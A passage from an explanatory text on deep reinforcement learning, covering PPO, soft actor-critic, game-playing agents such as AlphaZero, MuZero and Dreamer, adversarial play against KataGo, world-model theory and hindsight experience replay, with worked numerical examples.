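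Later agents came closer to the records. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) gives medians between 25 and 51 per cent for four of these agents. Much work since then has instead tried to reduce the amount of play agents need to learn. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) uses Atari100k, which allows about two hours of play per game, and still reports scores relative to the human tester.

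### PPO and soft actor-critic

For robots with continuous actions, policy gradient methods are more practical than DQN, but reusing the same data for several updates can push the policy much too far. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, discourages this by maximising the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

Here ρ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability when the agent collected the data. The *advantage* A is how much better the action did than expected. The clip function replaces any ρ outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer limit, and ε is usually 0.2.

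Suppose the corridor robot runs half the time, and in one trial it runs and breaks the parcel. The return is 0 and the average is 0.879, so A is −0.879. An ordinary policy gradient that reused this trial many times would almost eliminate running, even though running succeeds nine times in ten. With PPO, the objective stops improving once ρ falls to 0.8, which means the robot runs 40 per cent of the time, and further change requires new trials.

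Taking the minimum matters when the policy has moved in the wrong direction. If the robot now ran 70 per cent of the time, ρ would be 1.4. The unclipped term would be −1.23 and the clipped term −1.05. The objective would use the unclipped term because it is lower, so the update could still make running less likely.

Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, including hopping, swimming and walking, with a million steps of training on each. On a scale where the untrained policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, PPO averaged 0.82. Without clipping, the same method averaged −0.39, largely because it did very badly on one task, which was controlling a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah.

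*Soft actor-critic* (SAC), introduced by Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues in 2018, adds a term to the reward at each step:

r + τH(π(· | s))

H is the policy's *entropy*, which measures how unpredictable its choice of action is, and the *temperature* τ sets how much entropy counts. For the robot's single choice between walking (worth 0.903) and running (0.855), the best policy under this objective walks 72 per cent of the time at τ = 0.05 and 99 per cent at τ = 0.01. The agent keeps trying both actions while their values are close, and mostly stops trying one when it is clearly worse.

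Haarnoja and colleagues tested SAC on MuJoCo tasks ranging from a one-legged hopper to a humanoid, and found that it did about as well as PPO and other methods on the easier tasks and clearly better on the harder ones. SAC stores its data in a replay memory and can learn from it repeatedly, while PPO discards its data after a few updates. PPO remained popular where simulation takes little compute, and engineers later used it to train language models.

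### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

OpenAI applied PPO to Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes fight to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each hero makes some 20,000 decisions. The program, OpenAI Five, played mostly against its current self and otherwise against past versions. Over ten months it played the equivalent of 45,000 years. Its reward combined the result of the game with smaller amounts for events such as gaining gold or losing a hero, and people set the weights.

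OpenAI Five lost both of its matches against professionals in August 2018. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. OpenAI then opened it to the public for a few days, and it won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 competitive games. It lost the other 42 to 29 different teams, so a few people did find weaknesses.

These games used only 17 of the 117 heroes and excluded items that let a player control several units, which removed a large part of the strategy that professionals practise. OpenAI Five also received information about the game directly, as thousands of numbers, while its opponents had to read the screen and move a camera. OpenAI gave it an average reaction time of about 0.2 seconds, but all five heroes could observe everything visible to their team at once. Hand-written scripts made some choices, such as which items to buy. After these matches, OpenAI stopped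 competing in Dota 2 and used the same training system for a robot hand.

DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, in which each player builds an economy and an army while most of the map is hidden. It first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded human games. A program that trains only against itself may cycle through strategies, learning one that beats its latest strategy but loses to an older one, so DeepMind trained a *league* of agents. Some trained to beat every opponent in the league, while others, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in particular opponents. In the final version, 12 agents trained for 44 days.

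An early version of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, won all ten of its games against the professionals Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz. Critics objected that it could see the whole visible map without moving the camera, and that it sometimes issued commands in bursts faster than any person could. A version that had to use the camera lost a live game to Komincz. DeepMind kept the camera requirement for the final agent and limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds. Playing anonymously online in 2019, the final agent ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players with each of the game's three races.

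The version of AlphaStar trained only by imitation already ranked above 84 per cent of players, so AlphaStar learned much of its skill from human games. Unlike AlphaZero, neither AlphaStar nor OpenAI Five searched ahead before acting. DeepMind researchers later used StarCraft II to study learning from recorded games alone.

### Random seeds and training levels

Many of these comparisons rest on only a few training runs. A *random seed* fixes the chance events in a run, such as the network's initial weights. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) trained the same algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the averages differed enough to look like results from two different algorithms. With so few runs, a difference caused only by the seeds can be mistaken for an improvement in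 the algorithm.

More runs would help, but they take a lot of computing. Toromanoff and colleagues needed about a year on one graphics processor to train an agent once on each game, so they used a single seed for most games, although their paper was about better evaluation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran several algorithms 100 times on each of the 26 games in Atari100k. They found that medians from the usual handful of runs varied so much that some published rankings could have been due to chance. They recommended reporting confidence intervals and the *interquartile mean*, the average of the middle half of the runs.

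Atari agents are also tested on the same game they trained on, so a high score does not distinguish skill from memory. Karl Cobbe and colleagues designed Procgen, published in 2020, to separate the two. Its 16 games generate new levels automatically, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others. Agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones, and in most games they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. A later experiment with the Procgen game CoinRun showed that even an agent that handles new levels skilfully can head for the wrong object.

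Deep reinforcement learning agents can still perform poorly in environments they did not train on. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent trained with PPO for 30 million steps on a single environment performed steadily there, but its rewards stayed low on variations it had not seen. Varying the environment during training helped.

### A learning rule discovered by machine

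People wrote every update rule described so far. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that found one from data, without being given ideas such as value functions. The program learned the rule from simple tasks such as grid worlds, and agents could also use it to learn Atari games.

*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, larger attempt called DiscoRL, in which a second network acts as the learning rule. It takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets for the agent's own network to move towards. The outer training changes the rule so that agents using it earn more reward. Nobody specifies what the predictions should mean. According to Google DeepMind's *disco rl*, some of them turned out to indicate when large rewards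 were coming and how random the policy would soon be.

Disco57, the version of the learning rule discovered on the 57 Atari games, outscored the hand-designed methods it was compared with on those games, including MuZero, which plans with a learned model. It also outscored PPO and MuZero on Procgen, which is stronger evidence that the rule is general because the Procgen games weren't used to discover it. A second version, Disco103, was discovered on 103 environments, including Procgen.

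Outside tests of Disco103 have been less favourable, though they use much smaller networks and budgets. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) trained five agents per method on six tasks, with 4 million decisions each. The Atari agents received the console's memory contents instead of images. The table gives average final returns and standard deviations.

| Task | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 ± 3 | −82 ± 3 |
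| LunarLander | 94 ± 25 | 188 ± 74 |
| Breakout | 1.6 ± 0.5 | 9.2 ± 1.1 |
| Space Invaders | 220 ± 57 | 297 ± 46 |
| Qbert | 874 ± 467 | 409 ± 116 |
| Seaquest | 441 ± 94 | 389 ± 185 |

DQN has a higher average than Disco103 in four of the six tasks. With only five agents per method, the small difference in Seaquest is little evidence that either method is better. The four losses suggest that Disco103's advantage does not necessarily carry over to small networks and short training, but they do not contradict the original results, which used images and far more experience.

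Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested how well the rule copes with change by reversing the controls partway through training in Catch, a small game in which the agent moves a paddle under a falling object. Disco103 at first seemed to recover much better than DQN, leading by 0.52 in average score after the switch. But the apparent advantage came from the different sizes of the agents' replay memories, which affected how long each kept old data, and not from a better learning rule. When Luo made the sizes equal, DQN led by 0.09, and when Luo also emptied the memory at the switch, DQN led by 0.32.

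Poor settings could also explain a new rule's weak results. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) tests this on two multi-agent tasks, in 432 runs with different learning rates and entropy settings. The best settings changed Disco103's score by less than 0.02 on either task. They raised the score of a multi-agent version of PPO by 0.06 and 0.12, although the larger gain was too variable to rule out chance.

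Another approach uses language models to rewrite existing algorithms. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) reports a median improvement of 40 per cent over its own implementation of soft actor-critic on 17 simulated-robot tasks. On one task, pushing an object, the average return rose from 5 to 1,825, but with a standard deviation of 1,875. This wide spread suggests that the agent learned the task in some runs and hardly at all in others.

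## What is gained by combining learning with planning?

OpenAI Five, a model-free agent, needed the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, partly because such agents learn only from steps they have taken. An agent with a world model can also learn from steps it predicts, and it can compare the predicted results of several actions before choosing one. If the model is wrong, however, the agent learns and plans from wrong predictions.

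### Dyna

In 1991 Richard Sutton described *Dyna*, an agent that mixes real and imagined steps. After each real step, it does the following:

1. It updates one table entry by Q-learning.
2. It records in its world model which reward and next state followed.
3. It picks several states and actions that it has tried before, treats the model's predictions for them as real steps, and updates those entries too.

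In the corridor, an ordinary Q-learner had to cross from cell 1 to cell 4 ten times before its entry for the first move reached 0.766. A Dyna agent reaches the same value after one real crossing. That crossing puts all three moves in its model, and nine imagined crossings then change the table exactly as nine real ones would. The order of the imagined steps also matters. If the agent replays the three moves backwards from the goal, a single imagined pass raises the entry for the first move from 0 to 0.15, which is higher than its value after three real crossings without replay.

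DQN's replay memory has a similar effect, but it can only repeat steps the agent has stored. A learned model that generalises can also predict the result of an action the agent has never tried in that situation.

A model can also go out of date. When the agent's usual route is blocked, it soon runs into the obstacle and corrects the model. But it may never find a new shortcut, because it keeps planning with a model in which the old route is best. To address this, Sutton added a small bonus to imagined actions that the agent had not tried for a long time.

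### Monte Carlo tree search

An agent can also use a model when choosing an action. *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) simulates many continuations from the current state, focusing on the moves that look best so far. Rémi Coulom introduced it in 2006 for his Go program Crazy Stone. Early versions judged a position by playing random moves to the end of the game and recording who won. This suited Go because nobody had found a good formula for scoring an unfinished position.

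AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, uses a neural network in place of the random games. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used 800 simulations per move during training. Each simulation has three stages:

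1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the selection rule below until it reaches a position that is not yet in its search tree.
2. It adds that position to the tree, and the network evaluates it.
3. It uses the new value to update the average for every move on the path. The sign flips at each move, because a position that is good for one player is bad for the other.

In position s, the selection rule picks the move a with the highest score:

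Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

- Q(s, a) is the average value of the simulations that have chosen a in s.
- P(s, a) is the probability that the network gives to a.
- N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have chosen a in s.
- N(s) is the total of these numbers over all moves.
- c is a constant that sets how much the second term counts.

The first term favours moves that have led to good results. The second favours moves to which the network assigns a high probability, and it shrinks as the search visits a move more often.

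Suppose there are only two legal moves, c is 1, and the program has run 36 simulations. The network gave move A a probability of 0.8. A has 30 visits and an average value of 0.10. Move B has a probability of 0.2, 6 visits and an average of 0.15. Since √36 = 6, the scores are

A: 0.10 + 0.8 × 6/31 = 0.255

B: 0.15 + 0.2 × 6/7 = 0.321

The next simulation therefore tries B. If it reaches a bad position, with a value of −0.55, B's average drops to 0.05 and its score to 0.20. A's score is now 0.257, so the search goes back to A.

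### How a search trains the network

When the search ends, AlphaZero turns the visit counts into probabilities π. In training it picks its move at random with these probabilities, and in matches it plays the most visited move. The search has looked ahead and the network has not, so π is usually a better guide than the network's own probabilities. AlphaZero uses it as a training target. After each game, it adjusts the network to reduce

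(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

together with a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the result of the game (−1, 0 or 1), v is the value the network predicted, and p(a) is the probability it gave to move a. The first term pulls the predicted value towards the actual result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search.

Suppose in this example that B's average had been 0.2 throughout and A's 0.1. Of 800 simulations, about 205 would then go to A and 595 to B, so π would be 0.26 for A and 0.74 for B, although the network had favoured A by four to one. The second term of the network's loss would be 1.25, and training could reduce it to 0.57 by moving the network's probabilities all the way to π. The next search from a similar position would start by favouring B and could use its simulations to make finer distinctions. This is a form of policy iteration in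 which the search improves the policy and the network stores the improvement.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind built four programs along these lines, and each needed less from people than the one before.

| Program | Human games | Techniques specific to Go | Rules for use in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | No | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaZero (2017) | No | No | Yes |
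| MuZero (2019) | No | No | No |

AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in a database of human games, then improved by playing against itself. It beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none in October 2015, and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four to one in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and used no human games. After three days of training it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none.

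A Go position keeps its value when rotated or reflected, and AlphaGo Zero still used this symmetry to get eight training positions from each one it played. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move in only one direction. AlphaZero dropped the technique and used nearly identical settings for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), with a separately trained network for each. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and reinforcement learning, describes AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong.

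AlphaZero played 100-game matches against the champion programs Stockfish in chess and Elmo in shogi, and against a version of AlphaGo Zero in Go that had trained for three days. Experts had refined Stockfish's scoring formula for years.

| Game | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 60 | – | 40 |

Critics objected that a fixed minute per move and one gigabyte of memory for stored positions put Stockfish at a disadvantage. DeepMind later ran a 1,000-game match under normal time controls, in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. The Go result is less impressive than it looks, because DeepMind had also trained a version of AlphaGo Zero for far longer than three days.

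Stockfish examined about 70 million positions per second and AlphaZero only 80,000. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero compensates by using its network to concentrate the search on a few promising lines. They also suggest that AlphaZero's search, MCTS, is less vulnerable to mistakes because it averages over many positions, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. Stockfish assumes the best reply at every turn, so one badly misjudged position can determine its choice of move. Earlier chess programs that used MCTS without a strong network had been much weaker than programs like Stockfish.

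AlphaZero used the rules to work out which position follows each move, when a game is over and who has won. For many tasks, nobody can write such rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduces MuZero, which learns a model to search with. One network turns the current observation into a *hidden state*, a list of numbers. A second takes a hidden state and an action and outputs the next hidden state and a reward. A third takes a hidden state and outputs move probabilities and a value. MuZero searches as AlphaZero does, but uses only hidden states.

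Training adjusts MuZero's three networks together so that, several imagined moves ahead, their outputs match the rewards it received, the later search probabilities and the eventual results. A hidden state therefore doesn't have to look like a board, and it can leave out whatever has no effect on these, as the corridor robot's state leaves out the colour of the walls. MuZero receives a list of legal moves for the current position but not for imagined ones, so it could in principle search illegal continuations. Since these never occur in its games, the network soon gives them almost no probability.

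MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. It also set a new record on a benchmark of 57 Atari games, where earlier methods that planned with a learned model had done badly.

### How an amateur beat a superhuman Go program

In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program purely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. The attacker's search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although human amateurs could easily beat the attacker.

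The attack worked mainly by letting KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group and then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without help from a computer.

Search can miss such blunders because it relies on the network to choose which moves to examine and to evaluate the resulting positions. If the network misjudges the ring in every position along the way, the search does not detect the threat until the capture is only a few moves away. Self-play had rarely produced these rings, so training had not corrected the error. More simulations per move made the attack less successful but did not stop it.

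KataGo's developers added such positions to its training. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others: repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different kind of network. Some of the defences worked against the known attacks, but none held up against an attacker trained specifically to beat it, and most of the successful new attacks were again variations on the ring. AlphaZero's method evidently produces excellent play in the positions that self-play visits, but doesn't guarantee it in positions that an opponent can steer towards.

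### Dreamer

MuZero runs a search before every move. Dreamer, like the earlier Dyna, uses its model only for training, so it can act without searching first. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced the third version, DreamerV3.

Its world model is *latent*, meaning it predicts compressed codes rather than images. An encoder turns each image into a code, and a network with a memory predicts the next code from earlier codes and actions. Other networks predict the reward and whether the episode continues. A decoder reconstructs the image from the code, so the code must keep the image's contents.

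Dreamer trains its policy by starting from a recorded moment of real play and imagining 16 steps. At each step, the actor picks an action and the model predicts the next code and reward. With Dreamer's discount factor of 0.997, 16 steps cover less than 5 per cent of the total weight of future rewards, so a critic has to estimate the rest. The actor and critic learn from these sequences much as in other actor-critic methods. Meanwhile, the agent keeps playing and the model keeps learning from the new experience.

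Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks, using the same settings for every task and one graphics processor per agent. Most of the methods they compared it with had been designed or tuned for a single group of tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | DreamerV3's result |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, 200 million frames | 57 | Above MuZero |
| Procgen | 16 | Level with the best specialised method |
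| DMLab (3D mazes and puzzles) | 30 | Above rivals with ten times as much experience |
| Atari100k | 26 | Below EfficientZero, above the others |
| Robot control from sensor readings | 18 | Best of those compared |
| Robot control from images | 20 | Best of those compared |
| BSuite (tests of single skills) | 23 | Best of those compared |

EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero, also restarted some Atari levels early, which makes its lead hard to interpret. DreamerV3's performance fell sharply when Hafner and colleagues stopped its codes from learning to reconstruct images, and fell less when they stopped rewards and values from influencing the codes. MuZero's model learns only from signals such as rewards and values, so the two programs succeed with models trained to predict quite different things.

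### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft is a video game set in a new, randomly generated world each time. To get a diamond, a player has to collect or make 12 items in order, including wooden, stone and iron pickaxes. This takes an experienced player about 20 minutes. Earlier agents needed recordings of human play or a curriculum of easier tasks to get one.

DreamerV3 had neither. It received a sparse reward for each new item, and every agent that Hafner and colleagues trained with it found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play. None of the other methods they ran found one. An agent counted as successful if it found a diamond at any point in training, so the result is not a success rate per game. They also made blocks easier to break, as in earlier work, because an agent that chooses its actions partly at random seldom holds a key down for long enough.

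A robot that learned by 58 days of trial and error might break itself or something else. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, therefore set a harder problem for Dreamer 4, which had to get a diamond without ever playing the game during training. Its only data were 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid contractors, with their mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 trains in three phases:

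1. It learns a world model that predicts the next video frame from earlier frames and actions.
2. It learns to imitate the players on 20 tasks, such as obtaining a particular item, and to predict the reward for each task.
3. It improves the policy by reinforcement learning inside the world model, with a penalty for straying far from the imitated policy.

The penalty in the last phase matters because the agent can't test its policy in the real game. Without the penalty, the policy could drift into situations that the recordings never covered and learn to exploit the model's errors there.

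Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 games of 60 minutes, with raw images as input and mouse and keyboard actions as output. OpenAI's VPT, which had learned to imitate 270,000 hours of online video, made sticks in 53 per cent of games and rarely got further. An imitation policy built on Gemma 3, a model pretrained on images and text, did better, making an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent. Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in over 90 per cent of games and an iron one in 29 per cent, and it found a diamond in 0.7 per cent.

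Seven games show that the task is possible, but the results for the iron pickaxe are better evidence that training inside the model helps. Dreamer 4 did better after the third phase than after imitation alone, and the improvement was larger for harder items. During the test, it received a fixed sequence of prompts specifying which item to pursue next, so it did not have to work out that a diamond requires an iron pickaxe.

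To test Dreamer 4's model, Hafner and colleagues asked a person to play inside it. The player could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model. The earlier model tended to add large structures that the player had never built. However, Dreamer 4's model has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change over time.

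The model can learn most of what it knows from video with no record of the actions taken. When trained on all the video but only 100 hours of actions, it reached 85 per cent of the score it achieved with all the actions on one measure of image accuracy, and 100 per cent on another. This is useful because the internet holds a great deal of video but hardly any recordings of which buttons or keys people pressed. Other developers have used video models to generate worlds for training agents.

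### Brooks's argument against models

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that an agent does better without a model. He wrote that the world is its own best model because it is always up to date and a robot can observe it directly. Evolution took far longer to produce animals that perceive and move well than to develop human reasoning from there, which suggested to him that perception and movement are the hard part of intelligence.

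Brooks's robots had layers of simple behaviours that ran at the same time. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a higher one sent it towards distant places. Each layer linked sensors fairly directly to motors, and no central program kept a description of the room. Shakey's door routine worked similarly, checking its conditions again after every action, but Brooks thought the planner above it was unnecessary.

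The success of model-free learning gave his view new support. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar reached a professional level without explicitly predicting the next state. Their networks may still have learned to predict it, but examining the design alone would not show whether they did.

### A proof that general agents contain models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent which can reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment. The proof assumes that:

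- the environment has finitely many states, the agent can observe them fully, and every state is reachable from every other
- the probabilities of outcomes don't change over time, and there are at least two actions
- the agent is a deterministic *goal-conditioned policy*, one that takes the goal as an input
- for every goal up to *depth* n, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent

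The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals that the agent must achieve in sequence, and δ is the *failure rate*. A goal can also include alternatives, such as "fix the machine, or find an engineer and report it".

Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

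√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 at depth 11 and 0.075 at depth 101. Even an incompetent agent reveals a good deal if it can handle long goals. With δ = 0.9, the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best agent, but the error is again at most 0.075 at depth 901.

The method offers the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose the corridor robot's wheels slip one time in five, and an observer wants to find this out by watching the robot choose. The observer sets a goal that the robot can reach in either of two ways:

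- move right first, then try five times to move from cell 2 to cell 3, and succeed *at most* k times
- move left first, then make the same five attempts, and succeed *more than* k times

The first move commits the robot to one of the bets. The robot can't influence the wheels, so its best choice depends only on the odds.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best first move |
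|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 99.97% | Left |
| 1 | 0.7% | 99.3% | Left |
| 2 | 5.8% | 94.2% | Left |
| 3 | 26.3% | 73.7% | Left |
| 4 | 67.2% | 32.8% | Right |

The robot switches from left to right at k = 4, and dividing 4 by the 5 attempts gives the correct estimate, 0.8. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 has to switch at the same point, because the wrong bet is never nearly as good as the right one. More attempts give a finer estimate. The first move adds one subgoal and each attempt adds two (take the action in the right state, then get the outcome), so five attempts have a depth of 11.

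The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. For P = 0.01, at δ = 0.1 and depth 101, the error can reach 0.015, which is more than the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions without distinguishing such an event from one that never happens.

The result does not extend to agents with only immediate goals, which they must reach with their next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. If one key opens a door with probability 0.9 and another with 0.8, it picks the first key, just as it would if the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that even when such an agent always chooses optimally, its choices give no information about the size of any single probability.

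They also tested a simpler version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the method still worked on average. At depth 50, the mean error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. Because these agents planned with an explicit model, the experiment tests whether the method can recover a model, not whether model-free agents have one.

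### What the theorem leaves open

Brooks's robots each had a few built-in goals and could not accept a new one of depth 101, so they are not counterexamples. His claim that all intelligent behaviour could arise without a model is harder to defend, at least for agents that can pursue many long goals in a fully observable world. Richens and colleagues conclude that such an agent can't avoid the difficulty of learning a model, so designers might as well build one in. That conclusion goes further than the proof, because learning a model implicitly could still be easier in practice than designing one.

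The theorem also concerns only the information in a policy, not how the agent uses it. A huge table that lists the right first action for every state, history and goal would satisfy all the assumptions. An observer could extract the probabilities from it, but the agent would only look up entries and would never predict anything. Richens and colleagues note that the proof doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan.

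*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines the network inside an agent that plays Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle from the planning competitions. The agent, called DRC, learns by a model-free method, and its network repeats its internal computation several times before each action. It has no built-in procedure for prediction or search.

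Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, on the network's activity. For each square of the board, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed a map of the agent's upcoming moves. As the network repeated its computation, the map grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, much like a search that works from both ends.

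A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed the network's activity to represent a different route. The agent's behaviour changed with it, which is evidence that the plans help cause the moves. The plans also appeared at about the same stage of training as the agent's ability to solve more puzzles when given extra time to compute before moving, which is another sign of planning.

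This is much stronger evidence of planning than skilful play alone, and a table of stored answers would not produce it. But it comes from one type of network in one game, Sokoban, in which agents that don't think ahead do badly. The DRC network is also laid out as a grid that matches the board, which may make plans easier to form and to find.

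## How is one agent trained to reach many goals?

Most of the agents described so far learned a single task and had to be retrained for another. A goal-conditioned policy avoids this by taking the goal as an input, so the corridor robot can use the same policy to deliver its parcel to any cell.

### The goal as an input

Leslie Kaelbling published an early method for training one agent to reach many goals in 1993. Her agent kept a table with an entry for every combination of state, action and goal, and each step the agent took updated the entries for all goals at once. For example, a robot that moves from cell 2 to cell 3 on its way to cell 4 also learns how to get to cell 3.

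The reward now depends on the goal g:

r(s′, g) = 1 if the new state s′ satisfies g, and 0 otherwise

If the attempt ends on success, the goal-conditioned value function is

V(s, g) = the average of γ^(T − 1)

where T is the number of steps the policy takes to get from s to g. An attempt that never succeeds counts as 0. In the corridor without a parcel, with γ = 0.9, the best values from cell 1 are 1 for the goal "cell 2", 0.9 for "cell 3" and 0.81 for "cell 4". As Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *GCHR*, maximising a value of this kind amounts to maximising the discounted probability of reaching the goal. Q-learning keeps its update rule and needs only one change: every entry Q(s, a) becomes Q(s, a, g).

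If every state can be a goal, the table grows with the square of the number of states. The parcel corridor, with 20 states and 4 actions, already needs 1,600 entries. In 2015 Tom Schaul and colleagues at DeepMind replaced the table with a neural network, which they called a *universal value function approximator*. It takes a state and a goal as inputs and can estimate values for pairs that were not in its training data. But the reward is still sparse, because an untrained agent will rarely reach a random goal, so nearly all the rewards it receives are zero.

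### Hindsight experience replay

Suppose a robot tries to push a box to the left edge of a table, but the box ends up at the right edge. The attempt earns no reward, but it shows how to push a box to the right edge. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method, HER, that uses this information. HER stores each attempt in the replay memory with its original goal, and again with at least one goal that the agent did reach. This works because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do. The learning method has to be off-policy because the agent chose its actions while pursuing a different goal.

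Their simplest test is a row of n bits. Action i flips bit i, and the agent has n steps to turn a random starting pattern into a random target. It receives −1 for each step that doesn't produce the target. Here is a failed attempt with four bits and the target 1111:

| Step | Before | Bit flipped | After | Reward for goal 1111 | Reward for goal 1001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 | 1 | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
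| 2 | 1000 | 3 | 1010 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1010 | 4 | 1011 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1011 | 3 | 1001 | −1 | 0 |

Every step counts as a failure under the original goal, but if the final state is used as the goal, the last step counts as a success, and bootstrapping can carry that information back to the earlier steps. The agent can also relabel step 2 with the goal 1010, which it reached on that step.

DQN without relabelling solved this task for up to 13 bits, which have 8,192 possible patterns. With relabelling, it solved the task for up to 50 bits, which have about 10¹⁵ patterns. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar states would not have matched this result, because an agent can visit only a tiny fraction of so many patterns. The network presumably learned something close to the general rule of flipping any bit that differs from the goal.

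Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm on three tasks: pushing a box to a target, hitting a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. Without relabelling, their actor-critic method solved none of them, though adding a bonus for unfamiliar states helped a little with sliding. With relabelling, the arm learned all three almost perfectly, although half of the training attempts at lifting began with the box already in the gripper. Relabelling worked best when the new goals were four or eight random states from later in the same attempt.

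The usual remedy for sparse rewards is *reward shaping*, in which the designer adds smaller rewards for progress. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried several rewards based on the distance between the object and the target, but the arm learned none of the tasks under any of them, even with HER. In some runs it learned not to touch the box, because an untrained arm usually moves the box the wrong way, which lowers its reward. Relabelling also sped up learning when the designer cared about only one goal, and training on many goals was faster still.

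On a physical robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials. The camera's estimates of the box's position contained small errors that were absent in the simulator. After retraining with about a centimetre of random error added, the policy succeeded in all five trials. Five trials is a small sample, but the policy had been trained only in simulation.

### When relabelling rewards a lucky gamble

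Bits always flip when the agent flips them. When outcomes depend on chance, relabelling can make a bad gamble look good.

Suppose an agent practises ten goals equally often, and one of them is to reach the far side of a ravine. The agent can walk round in eight steps, or it can jump, which works one time in ten. Otherwise it falls and the attempt ends. With γ = 0.9, walking is worth 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, and jumping is worth 0.1.

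Now suppose the agent jumps 1,000 times while it explores, 100 of them with the far side as its goal. Those 100 jumps give 10 successes and 90 failures. HER adds a copy of every jump with the place where it ended as the goal. Of all 1,000 jumps, the 100 that landed on the far side become 100 more successes for that goal, while the 900 falls become successes at reaching the bottom. For the far side, the memory holds 110 successes and 90 failures. Jumping appears to be worth 0.55, so the agent jumps.

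Schroecker and Isbell (2020) call this *hindsight bias* in *Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. They demonstrate it on a grid where an agent must walk around a cliff while random disturbances can push it sideways. An agent trained with HER learns a shorter path that runs too close to the edge.

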